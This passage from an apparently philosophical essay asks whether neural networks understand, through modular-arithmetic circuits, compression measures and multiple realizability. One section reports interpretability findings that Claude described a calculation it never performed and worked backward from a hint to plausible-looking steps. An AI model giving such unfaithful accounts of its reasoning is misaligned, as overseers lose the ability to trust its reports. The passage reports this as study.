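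Part of this doubt disappears for the modular addition network. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one for an exception like Kripke's. Training also set a standard for mistakes by penalizing any answer but the correct remainder.

A related doubt remains about what the network is adding, or whether it is adding at all. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that a transformer trained to multiply with remainders does it by turning multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. The trick is easiest to see with remainders after division by 7. The powers of 3 then run

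3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1.

To multiply 2 by 6, which are second and third in the list, we add their positions, 2 + 3, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

The same trick works in reverse. If a network adds with remainders after division by 112, and we relabel its inputs and outputs using a list like this one, it multiplies the numbers from 1 to 112 with remainders after division by 113, although nothing inside it has changed. We therefore can't tell from its circuit alone whether it has grasped a principle of addition or one of multiplication. That depends on what its symbols stand for, which we can learn only by looking outside the network, at its training data or the way people use it.

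A defender of internal criteria could reasonably answer that the network grasps the structure the two operations share, since mathematicians regard them as the same structure. But learning to add on a clock doesn't teach a child to multiply, and people would normally describe what she has grasped in terms of hours.

The multiplication study also shows how easily researchers can overlook a principle. When networks trained on this task are analyzed with a kind of frequency suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter. Earlier work had used a different kind and found that the networks used all the frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. Researchers who find no general algorithm in some other model may likewise just not have analyzed it in the right terms.

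### A model that explains a method it didn't use

We usually expect someone who grasps a principle to apply it, explain it and extend it to new kinds of problem. The modular addition network can only apply its principle. It cannot explain the principle because it does not produce language, and it would need a new symbol and more training to add hours on a 114-hour clock. LLMs can at least attempt all three.

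Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two processes run in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out the last digit from a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them.

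Claude's mistake about how it reached 95 doesn't show that it fails to understand addition. Explaining why an answer is right is different from reporting how one reached it. The schoolbook method does explain why the answer is 95, and a pupil who gave that explanation would get full marks. People are often no better at reporting their own processing. De Sousa mentions a rule for staying upright on a bicycle, which is to turn the handlebars so that the curve of your path is proportional to your angle of imbalance divided by the square of your speed. Almost nobody who can ride a bicycle could tell you that, and many would give a wrong account if asked.

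The mismatch matters more if the explanation never affects the calculation. A model that explains the method correctly would then be like someone who can state the law of gravitation but keeps misapplying it. The older GPT models that Reid and Vempala tested came close to this, since they could write out Euclid's method better than they could follow it.

To find out whether a model's stated method matters, we have to check whether the answer depends on it. Anthropic has examples where it does and where it doesn't. When Claude solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the step it described, taking the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes said it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to produce steps that led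 to the hint. All of these explanations seemed plausible, so the researchers could tell them apart only by the internal evidence.

The shortcut for 36 + 59 is also less general than carrying digits, the method Claude described. It works only when the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, since otherwise a different number with the same last digit would be closer to the estimate. Some LLMs may use something more like the modular addition network's algorithm. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, reports that researchers at MIT found LLMs that represent numbers along a helix and add by rotating it. A helix combines circles, which are good for tracking digits, with a straight line, which is good for tracking size.

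In ordinary arithmetic, then, Claude 3.5 Haiku has the abilities that make up a grasp of addition, but they are not well connected. It calculates a sum one way, explains the calculation another way, and recognizes in surprising contexts that a sum is needed. A person with the same abilities would probably have connected them. Claude can connect them too when it writes down its steps and works from them, because the written steps become part of the input for what it writes next.

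### Principles found during use

Writing things down matters even more for principles that a model hasn't learned yet. Beckmann and Queloz were pessimistic about this fluid kind of understanding, in which a model works out a new principle during use. They said LLMs usually struggle on ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles, to find rules that seem obvious to people, such as that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. They also mentioned critics who think LLMs only combine heuristics or ready-made program templates, but replied that a template learned in training can still embody some understanding.

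A result from before their paper counted against that pessimism. François Chollet, who created ARC, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of a non-public set of ARC puzzles, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o3 on other ARC puzzles, so the format wasn't new to it. But each puzzle has its own rule, so training on some puzzles doesn't reveal the rules of others.

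New mathematics is a more demanding test than ARC. A model that proves a theorem nobody has proved before can't have recalled the proof from its training data. If the proof also uses a method that covers a class of problems, the method is general in the way the top tier requires, and by any ordinary standard the model has found a principle during use.

A principle found this way is much easier to access than the modular addition network's, which researchers had to work hard to extract from the weights. A model solving a new problem has fixed weights, so whatever it discovers has to be in its activations or in the text it writes. A finished proof expresses the principle in words and symbols, so other people can check, teach and improve it.

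Wu's caution about ARC also applies here, since any separate software that rejects failed attempts deserves some of the credit. But a proof checker can only reject bad proofs, and something else has to produce a good one. Those who agree with Freeborn that understanding belongs to the whole deployed system can credit the model and the checker together.

A harder problem for grading understanding by mechanisms is that when a model discovers a proof, the evidence is the text it wrote. That text needn't record how the model found the proof, just as a model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it had used. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human work to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, and its method captured only a fraction of the computation. A long mathematical argument is far beyond what that method could trace. None of this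 makes the proof less correct, but it makes it harder to tell which mechanism produced it.

We can still test how well a model grasps what it has found. We could change a condition of the theorem and ask which step of the proof fails, or pose a related problem that needs the same idea. These are tests of ability, like the highest level in Reid and Vempala's ranking. We could also ask again in a new conversation. A mathematician who discovers a method usually remembers the idea the next day, but a model with fixed weights does not unless someone gives it the proof to read or trains it further.

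## Whether compression measures understanding

A mathematician who can reproduce her proof the next day usually remembers the main idea and a few standard moves and works out the rest again, rather than memorizing every line. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) bases a theory of understanding on this observation. Wilkenfeld, who teaches logic, thinks that students who have just crammed for an exam might recite more facts about logic than he could, including a derivation of twenty or thirty steps. He hasn't memorized the derivation because he can rebuild it from the rules and some general strategies.

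On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate, shorter representation. Another graduate student he knew once memorized a whole proof to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten a step in the middle, he would have been stuck, much as LOOK-UP fails when a line is missing from its table.

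If understanding is compression, we might be able to measure it in bits, which Wilkenfeld mentions as a possible advantage of his view. *Why We Care about Understanding* defends the weaker claim that understanding is having a mental model of how the parts of a subject are related, and that compression is only the "shadow" of such a model. If something can compress data about a subject without modeling the subject, it has understanding on the first view but not on the second.

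### Counting the bits

Freeborn takes his idea of a real regularity from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote about "real patterns" in 1991. In Freeborn's version, a pattern in some data is real if a finite description of the data is shorter than a full list and also predicts data much more reliably than chance. The minimum description length principle, from information theory, makes "shorter" exact by splitting the description in two:

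total length = L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state whatever H leaves open about the data D. The best hypothesis minimizes L(H) + L(D | H), so making H one bit longer is worthwhile only if it saves more than one bit on the data.

The table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possible answers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits to store, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. Someone who notices that a + b and b + a always have the same answer needs only 6,441 entries. Someone who knows the rule can write it in a programming language as (a+b)%113, which is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character.

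| Description of the addition table | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| Every entry | 87,000 |
| One entry for each pair, ignoring order | 44,000 |
| The rule in nine characters, plus 100 exceptions | 2,100 |
| The rule in nine characters | 72 |

The third row is for a table with 100 misprinted entries, which we want to reproduce with its mistakes. For each misprint, we need 13.6 bits to specify its position and 6.8 to specify its value. The rule no longer holds for every entry, but it still makes the description about 40 times shorter.

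A lookup table does not compress the data. It leaves no uncertainty about them, so L(D | H) is zero, but L(H) equals the length of the data. Dr Decode can therefore make a precise objection to LOOK-UP without relying on the metaphor of grasping.

### How long is a network?

The formula is much harder to apply to a neural network. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on this table. From the layer sizes they list, its attention layer has 65,536 weights and its MLP has 131,072. At the usual 32 bits each, those weights take about 6.3 million bits, roughly 72 times as many as the table. The count is also the same whether the network has memorized its training sums or learned to add, so we can't use it to determine which has happened.

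Most of those bits don't matter. Training starts from random weights and leaves much of the randomness in place, and a weight of 0.41 might work just as well as 0.41372. We want the length of the shortest description that preserves what the network does. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute this length, but any compressed version sets an upper limit on it.

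DeMoss and colleagues find such versions by simplifying the weights. They replace large matrices with products of thinner ones where they can. A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 entries, but if ten independent patterns capture nearly everything in it, about 6,400 numbers are enough. They then round the numbers and check that the simplified network still performs nearly as well on the training data:

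|loss(simplified) − loss(original)| < ε.

The researchers tried many combinations of thinning and rounding the weights, compressed each acceptable result with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and kept the shortest file. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made by compressing the raw weights.

They tracked this length while networks learned to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. In networks trained with penalties that favor simplicity, the length rose during memorization and fell as the network began to get new problems right. Without such penalties, it mostly rose and stayed high, and the networks never learned to generalize. Beckmann and Queloz cite the drop in length as a sign that a network has replaced a large collection of examples with something more compact.

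The drop probably happens when the network discards its memorized answers, rather than when it finds the rule. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the general algorithm develops while the memorized answers are still present. A network that holds both should need a long description, which should shrink only when the memorized answers are removed.

The result also depends on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, without thinning the matrices, they could no longer see the rise and fall in addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay alone. When they compressed the raw weights, the length barely changed. Someone using only these cruder methods could have concluded that little had changed inside the networks.

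Even the better tool falls far short of the nine-character rule. A short description is supposed to guarantee that a network will do well on new cases, through bounds such as

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

which holds with probability 1 − δ. K is the length of the description and n is the number of training examples. The addition network trained on 20% of the table, or about 2,550 examples, so the bound is useless unless K is below roughly 5,000 bits. None of the networks was compressible enough to give a useful bound. We can therefore trust the measure to show that a network became simpler, but not to show how close it came to the simplest solution. DeMoss and colleagues report that Lotfi and colleagues did obtain informative bounds for LLMs in 2024, by training models specially designed to be compressible.

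### Other ways to measure it

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a measure called the local learning coefficient. Consider all the settings of the weights near a trained network that raise its loss by less than ε. If V(ε) is the volume of that region, then for small ε, roughly,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the coefficient. Each time we halve ε, we need about λ more bits to say where the region is. If all the weights matter independently, λ is half their number. If many of them can change without affecting the loss, λ is smaller, and we can describe the network more briefly. Researchers estimate it by nudging the weights at random and recording how the loss responds, so they don't have to choose a rounding scheme or a file compressor.

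Prequential coding avoids describing the weights. Suppose you want to send me the addition table, and we both have the same untrained network and training program. You send the first answers in full, and we both train our networks on them. From then on, you send only enough to correct the network's prediction of each new answer, which takes −log₂ p bits if the network gave the right answer probability p. If the network guesses blindly for the first 2,554 entries, which are 20% of the table, and is almost always right after that, you send about 17,400 bits, plus the training program, instead of 87,000, whereas you would save nothing if the network only memorized.

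Prequential coding answers the worry that a network with millions of bits of weights can't be a short description of a small table. But it measures how efficiently a system learns, not what the system contains after training. If someone worked out the weights on paper and entered them by hand, the network might contain the same algorithm as a trained one, but it would have no learning record to measure.

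Another approach is to examine the function a network computes. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and apply a simple linear formula within each. A network that treats every training example as a special case may need many regions. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes how researchers extended this idea to networks of any kind with a measure called the linear mapping number. They used it to track the compression that accompanies generalization in modular arithmetic, operations on permutations, and a logical task called XOR. The total size of the weights, an older measure of complexity, does not reveal this compression.

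DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind the late jump in accuracy. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) had more cautiously proposed that if complicated solutions are easy to reach from a typical starting point and simple ones are not, a model will find a complicated one first and improve on new cases only later, as it moves toward a simpler one. The paper presents this as only one route to the jump, and notes that networks can make the jump without any explicit penalty on complexity. So a fall in description length is good evidence that a network has changed how it solves a task, but it may not cause the change.

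### Why a lower loss is not enough

Developers of LLMs rarely measure L(H), but they constantly measure something close to L(D | H). Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains the connection. An LLM gives each token a probability based on the text before it, so the number of bits needed to encode a text of T tokens is

L(text) = the sum of −log₂ p(token | earlier tokens).

The pretraining loss is this total divided by T. (Developers often use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) A lower loss therefore means better compression of the text, as long as we don't count the length of the model. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 gigabytes, so if we included it, the compressed version of a one-gigabyte file would be far larger than the original.

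In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, which it tested on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as built on training a compressor, and proposes that developers use the loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.76 needs 23% fewer bits per token than one with a loss of 0.99.

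Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.15 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate.

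This is strong evidence that OpenAI's models now predict code much better, but it doesn't show what they learned. Suppose a file contains 1,000 routine tokens, such as brackets and familiar names, and ten tokens that depend on what the program is for. One model saves 0.05 bits on each routine token, and another saves five bits on each of the ten hard tokens. Both save 50 bits, so their losses fall by the same amount, but only the second has learned something about what the program does. Using held-out code rules out simple recall of the test files, but not recall of conventions that recur throughout a company's code.

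The OpenAI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known argument for a closer link between compression and understanding. To predict the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story, a model has to follow the facts, lies and motives. *Why We Care about Understanding* quotes his conclusion that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The argument works for that one token but less well for the average loss over a whole library, because the culprit's name is a tiny part of the text and a model can lower its average in many other ways. It may become more persuasive as losses fall, since a model that has exhausted the easy regularities has to find harder ones. But the harder ones may include many rare facts as well as principles.

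Models with similar losses can differ in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar pattern in open-weight models, which anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their scores on a general index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models.

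Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison, and that the set of held-out code is small. Even perfect measurements would give only one of the two terms in the formula, L(D | H), which an ability theorist like Dr Benchmark can calculate from a model's predictions. Finding the other term, L(H), requires examining the model or how it learned.

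### Shortcuts compress too

Adding L(H) doesn't solve every problem, because a shortcut can have a very short description. Suppose we want to label photographs as showing a cow or a camel. The two are equally common, so a label takes one bit. Most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand, and a rule that uses the background is right 95% of the time. Say this rule takes 100 bits to state, while a rule that recognizes the animals by their shape takes 1,000 bits and makes no mistakes.

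For 1,000 photographs, the background rule needs another 286 bits to correct its errors. This brings its total to 386 bits, well below the 1,000 bits for the rule about shape. For 10,000 photographs, the background rule's total is 2,964 bits, so the rule about shape has the lower total. More data can therefore favor the better rule, but only if the data include some cows on sand.

Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points that lie near a simple curve, with some random error. A much more complicated curve can follow the points more closely, and stating it may take less space than stating the simple curve and then correcting it at all 22 points. He accepts that the complicated curve then gives more understanding of those 22 points alone. But anyone who wants to understand how the points fit into the wider world should prefer the simple curve, because it gives more accurate information about new points.

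*Why We Care about Understanding* makes the same distinction in its formula. The aim is to minimize

L(D_future | M) + λL(M),

where M is the mental model and λ sets how much we care about simplicity (it has nothing to do with the local learning coefficient). Nobody has the future data, so people and machines have to use past data instead. A short description of past data then shows understanding only to the extent that the past cases are varied enough to expose a shortcut.

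### Subjects that don't compress

A list of capitals is nearly incompressible because no rule leads from Poland to Warsaw or from Somalia to Mogadishu, so someone who knows them all has not shortened the list. Storing the list can still help compress other text. If a library mentions Warsaw as the capital of Poland a thousand times, a model that stores the fact once can predict all thousand mentions. Compression therefore measures, to some extent, knowledge of the facts in the middle tier of the three-tier account, but it is a much better measure of understanding principles.

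History lies somewhere in between. *Why We Care about Understanding* credits historians with "schematic" understanding, which uses loose patterns such as political pressures and human motives instead of laws. For example, while writing the paper, Wilkenfeld couldn't remember who Archduke Franz Ferdinand was or who had killed him. But he knew that the assassination had led to the First World War, so he correctly inferred that the victim was important and the killers foreign.

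A historian's model will always compress its subject less than Newton's laws compress the motions of the planets. This doesn't mean the historian understands less well, since there may be little more to find. A fair grade would compare the compression someone has achieved with the best possible, but no general method can compute the best possible. We can therefore use compression to compare two historians of the same war, or two stages of one network, but not a historian and a physicist.

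It is also possible to compress too much. Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with people in 2025, using classic psychology experiments on how people sort things into categories such as birds and furniture. They scored each way of grouping things by

I(things; categories) + β × distortion.

The first term is the number of bits of information a thing's category gives about which thing it is, so it grows as the categories get finer. The second measures how much the things within a category differ, and β sets how much those differences count. The models' groupings broadly matched people's, but the models captured less well how typical each thing is of its category. People, for example, find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. By this score, the models balanced bits against detail more efficiently than people did.

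More efficient compression doesn't always mean better understanding, or the models would understand birds better than we do. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep distinctions because they are useful, even when this makes their categories less efficient. For example, someone looking after a penguin needs to know that it can't fly. But the study scored people and models on only one kind of similarity, so it counts distinctions that serve other purposes as inefficient. A broader set of tasks might show that people's categories are efficient after all.

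### Which language, and the structure of what

The rule for clock arithmetic takes nine characters only because the programming language already contains addition and remainders, which we would otherwise have to define first. The shortest descriptions of the same data in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters for a whole library, but it can matter a lot for a table of 87,000 bits. Wilkenfeld says the choice of language makes little difference if the data are rich enough, but the data for a small network's task may not be.

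Logic shows how misleading a short vocabulary can be. Logicians can replace "and," "or," "not" and "if" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. The price is that "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

*Why We Care about Understanding* calls this a false economy for everyday reasoning, because L(M) falls but L(D | M) rises. But discovering that one symbol is enough is an advance for someone who wants to understand logic itself. Whether a compression shows understanding therefore depends partly on what we want the system to understand.

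Each method for measuring a network's complexity uses its own coding language. DeMoss and colleagues can detect a regularity if it lets them thin or round the weights, but a network might be simple in a way that neither step reveals. Researchers once missed the simplicity of networks that do modular multiplication because they analyzed them with an unsuitable kind of frequency. So although a short description shows that a network is simple, a network may also be simple when nobody has found one.

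A final objection is that a compressed file understands nothing. A zip program can shorten an astronomy textbook without any model of the planets. *Why We Care about Understanding* replies that the program does pick up some structure, because it finds repeated strings and gives common symbols shorter codes. Delétang and colleagues turned an ordinary file compressor into a crude generator of new data. But the program captures the structure of the file, not of the planets. Kepler's laws shorten Tycho Brahe's records of the planets and also predict where Venus will be next week. A stenographer could shorten the same records by inventing abbreviations, but the abbreviations would not help with that prediction.

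That seems to be the right reply, but it means we can't measure understanding in bits alone. Even if the stenographer and Kepler saved the same number of bits, we would still have to find out what each had captured. Wilkenfeld replies instead that his account applies only to people. A computer can easily encode a proof by the pattern of its symbols, but a person would find that almost impossible, so the compressions people use tend to be the ones that reflect understanding. We can't rely on that tendency with an LLM, because it can store far more symbol patterns than any person, and training it to predict text rewards storing them.

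## Whether different mechanisms can realize the same understanding

Two systems might understand the same thing through different mechanisms. If so, anyone who requires one particular mechanism for understanding will wrongly conclude that some systems don't understand.

### Octopuses, money and corkscrews

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this kind of argument about pain in 1967. He objected to identifying pain with a physical state of the brain, as some philosophers did, because every creature capable of pain would then have to share that state, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any aliens. He thought that very unlikely. They could share a functional state, which is defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. Jerry Fodor extended the point to whole sciences in 1974. Economics has laws about money, but coins, banknotes and signed checks have nothing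 interesting in common physically, so defining money by its metal would leave out most of it.

Different mechanisms might realize the same understanding, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. This is a problem for mechanistic criteria. Beckmann and Queloz look for concepts among the directions in a model's activations, but nobody knows whether a person's concept of a cat is a direction in her brain activity, and we don't need to know this to credit her with the concept.

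A looser criterion may admit too much, as Ned Block argued in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagined each person in China doing the job of one neuron for an hour and passing on signals by radio. Together they could have the functional organization of a mind, but Block doubted that the whole arrangement would feel anything. Yet tying minds to the details of human brains would be chauvinism against Martians whose brains differ from ours. Criteria for understanding face a similar dilemma. Requiring numbers on a circle excludes a child who adds on her fingers, while requiring only right answers admits the machine that looks up every reply.

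Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro accept that multiple realization is possible but argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that real cases are rarer than philosophers suppose. To count, two systems must do the same thing, and they must differ in ways that affect how they do it. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design don't qualify, because both pull the cork in the same way. Many biological examples fail for a similar reason. Researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see. But the rewired tissue had developed much of the organization of ordinary visual cortex, and the ferrets' vision was less sharp.

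Under their argument, how much a required mechanism would exclude is an empirical question. Neural networks are better test cases than ferrets because researchers can train hundreds of them on one task and inspect every part.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers call the standard circuit for modular addition the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that some networks use a different algorithm. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed every attention weight at the same value, so attention could only add its inputs together.

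Both networks place the numbers around circles. The Clock algorithm then multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to add their angles. The other, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two inputs' positions, which usually falls inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 through the center to 7.

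| Sum | Where the midpoint lies |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | On the 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 87% of the way from the center to the 7 |
| 9 + 5 | Halfway from the center to the 7 |
| 10 + 4 | At the center |

Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by computing which line is nearest to the midpoint. It has to treat both ends of a line alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. Ordinary neurons compute absolute values more easily than they multiply.

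The last row of the table shows the Pizza's weakness. The midpoint of any two opposite numbers is the center, where all the lines cross, so 10 + 4 looks the same as 9 + 3. The formula for the scores has an extra factor because of this:

Clock: score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)
Pizza: score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b) / n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n),

where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, n is the modulus and k is the frequency. The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It shrinks toward zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. With one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention, and the Clock formula about 75%. That network got only 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on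 another. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get everything right.

By Polger and Shapiro's standard, this looks like a real case of multiple realization, because both algorithms add correctly but by different steps. Zhong and colleagues could also move networks from one algorithm to the other by gradually strengthening attention, and they found signs of hybrids in between.

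Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained and examined groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group's input, and the points formed the same filled disc. Adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza does, produces such a disc. They then compared hundreds of networks and found the two types almost indistinguishable in this respect. They conclude that the Clock could exist but doesn't arise in practice.

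Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The points form the surface of a doughnut, which keeps both positions separate. But flattening that surface gives a disc, so they treat the two shapes as versions of one solution. This resembles Polger and Shapiro's reply about the ferrets, in which an apparent difference shrinks on closer inspection. The Clock and Pizza networks still differ somewhat, however. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. The result was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

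There may also be a reason why different networks arrange numbers in circles. According to *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a network that has learned well enough that the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter will arrange them along a closed loop. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies. Yet only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict test for circles, and fewer than 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others had lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left largely unexplained. Networks that nobody has yet explained may be the best candidates for a different way to add.

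### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a short list of candidates, and only 10 is on both lists.

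This method is exact because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 has no factors to use, but a network can do something similar with frequencies. At each frequency, its neurons respond to a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and only the correct answer is in the group at every frequency. If this account is correct, the number of frequencies should grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did. When the modulus was 66, which does have factors, every type of network favored frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups.

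Whether there is one mechanism or several depends on the level of description. The Clock and Pizza circuits differ in whether they multiply, but they narrow down an answer in the same way, by using several overlapping clues. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) had already distinguished strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Its experiments favored weak universality.

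A sufficiently abstract description will fit any two systems that produce the right answer. The remainder account is much more specific, because it predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. But researchers who grade understanding by mechanism must still fix the level of description before they examine the systems. Otherwise they can choose a level that makes the mechanisms look the same or different, as they please.

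### Two readings of the same networks

Chughtai and colleagues studied networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. Given two rearrangements of five objects, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 pairs.

The researchers concluded that the network turns each of the two rearrangements into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. It then gives its highest score to the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product. Rotations of a circle are matrices too, so the Clock would be a special case of this method. Two patterns that this theory predicts explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers kept only those patterns, the network's loss fell by 70%.

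In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into sets, such as all those that put object 5 in first place. Each neuron receives one value from each input, and the two values cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the set. Enough of these yes-or-no clues identify the answer without matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues found no sign of such multiplication, except in one trivial case, and argued that most of the evidence for the matrix theory fitted theirs equally well.

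They also made a prediction that doesn't follow from the matrix theory. Each neuron loses information because it outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. If the important thing is whether the inputs cancel, a neuron that outputs the absolute value of the sum should do better. When the researchers made this change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

That evidence turned out not to be decisive. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the same interventions to a network in which they knew the grouping theory couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. They also found structure that the two earlier teams had overlooked, which explains both the matrix patterns and the groups.

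To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running every pair of inputs. For 45 of 100 networks, the program proved that at least 95% of answers were right, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. A similar program based on the grouping theory could not prove a minimum accuracy for any of the networks. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half the networks they trained.

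The first two studies each partly described the same mechanism for combining permutations, though they could easily be mistaken for evidence that networks do this in two ways. Two published explanations of the same task don't establish that there are two mechanisms, which multiple realization requires.

### When too many explanations fit

Wu and colleagues could improve on the earlier explanations because those were incomplete. A harder case arises when several explanations pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation ever pick out just one. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as

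(A or B) and not (A and B)

or as

(A and not B) or (B and not A),

and in many other ways. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list every possible circuit in it.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 interpretations as different arrangements of logical steps, all consistent with the activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where swapping activations between inputs had exactly the effects the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether. Larger networks generally had more explanations, and no network in the main experiment had only one circuit with only one interpretation.

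These numbers probably overstate the problem. Many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily in a network this small, and a task with four possible inputs provides few ways to test an explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, and a language model performs far more. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so more complex data don't automatically solve the problem.

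Whether it matters that several explanations fit a network equally well depends on why we want an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that works will do. The differences matter more for grading. If one explanation has a general rule and another, equally good one has a list of special cases, we can't tell from the evidence whether to credit the network with a principle. If all the explanations have a general rule, we can award the grade without choosing among them.

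Causal abstraction is the framework behind tests that swap activations to see whether a network follows an algorithm. Such a test needs a mapping that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually require the mapping to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They also found a perfect match between an algorithm for completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name and language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

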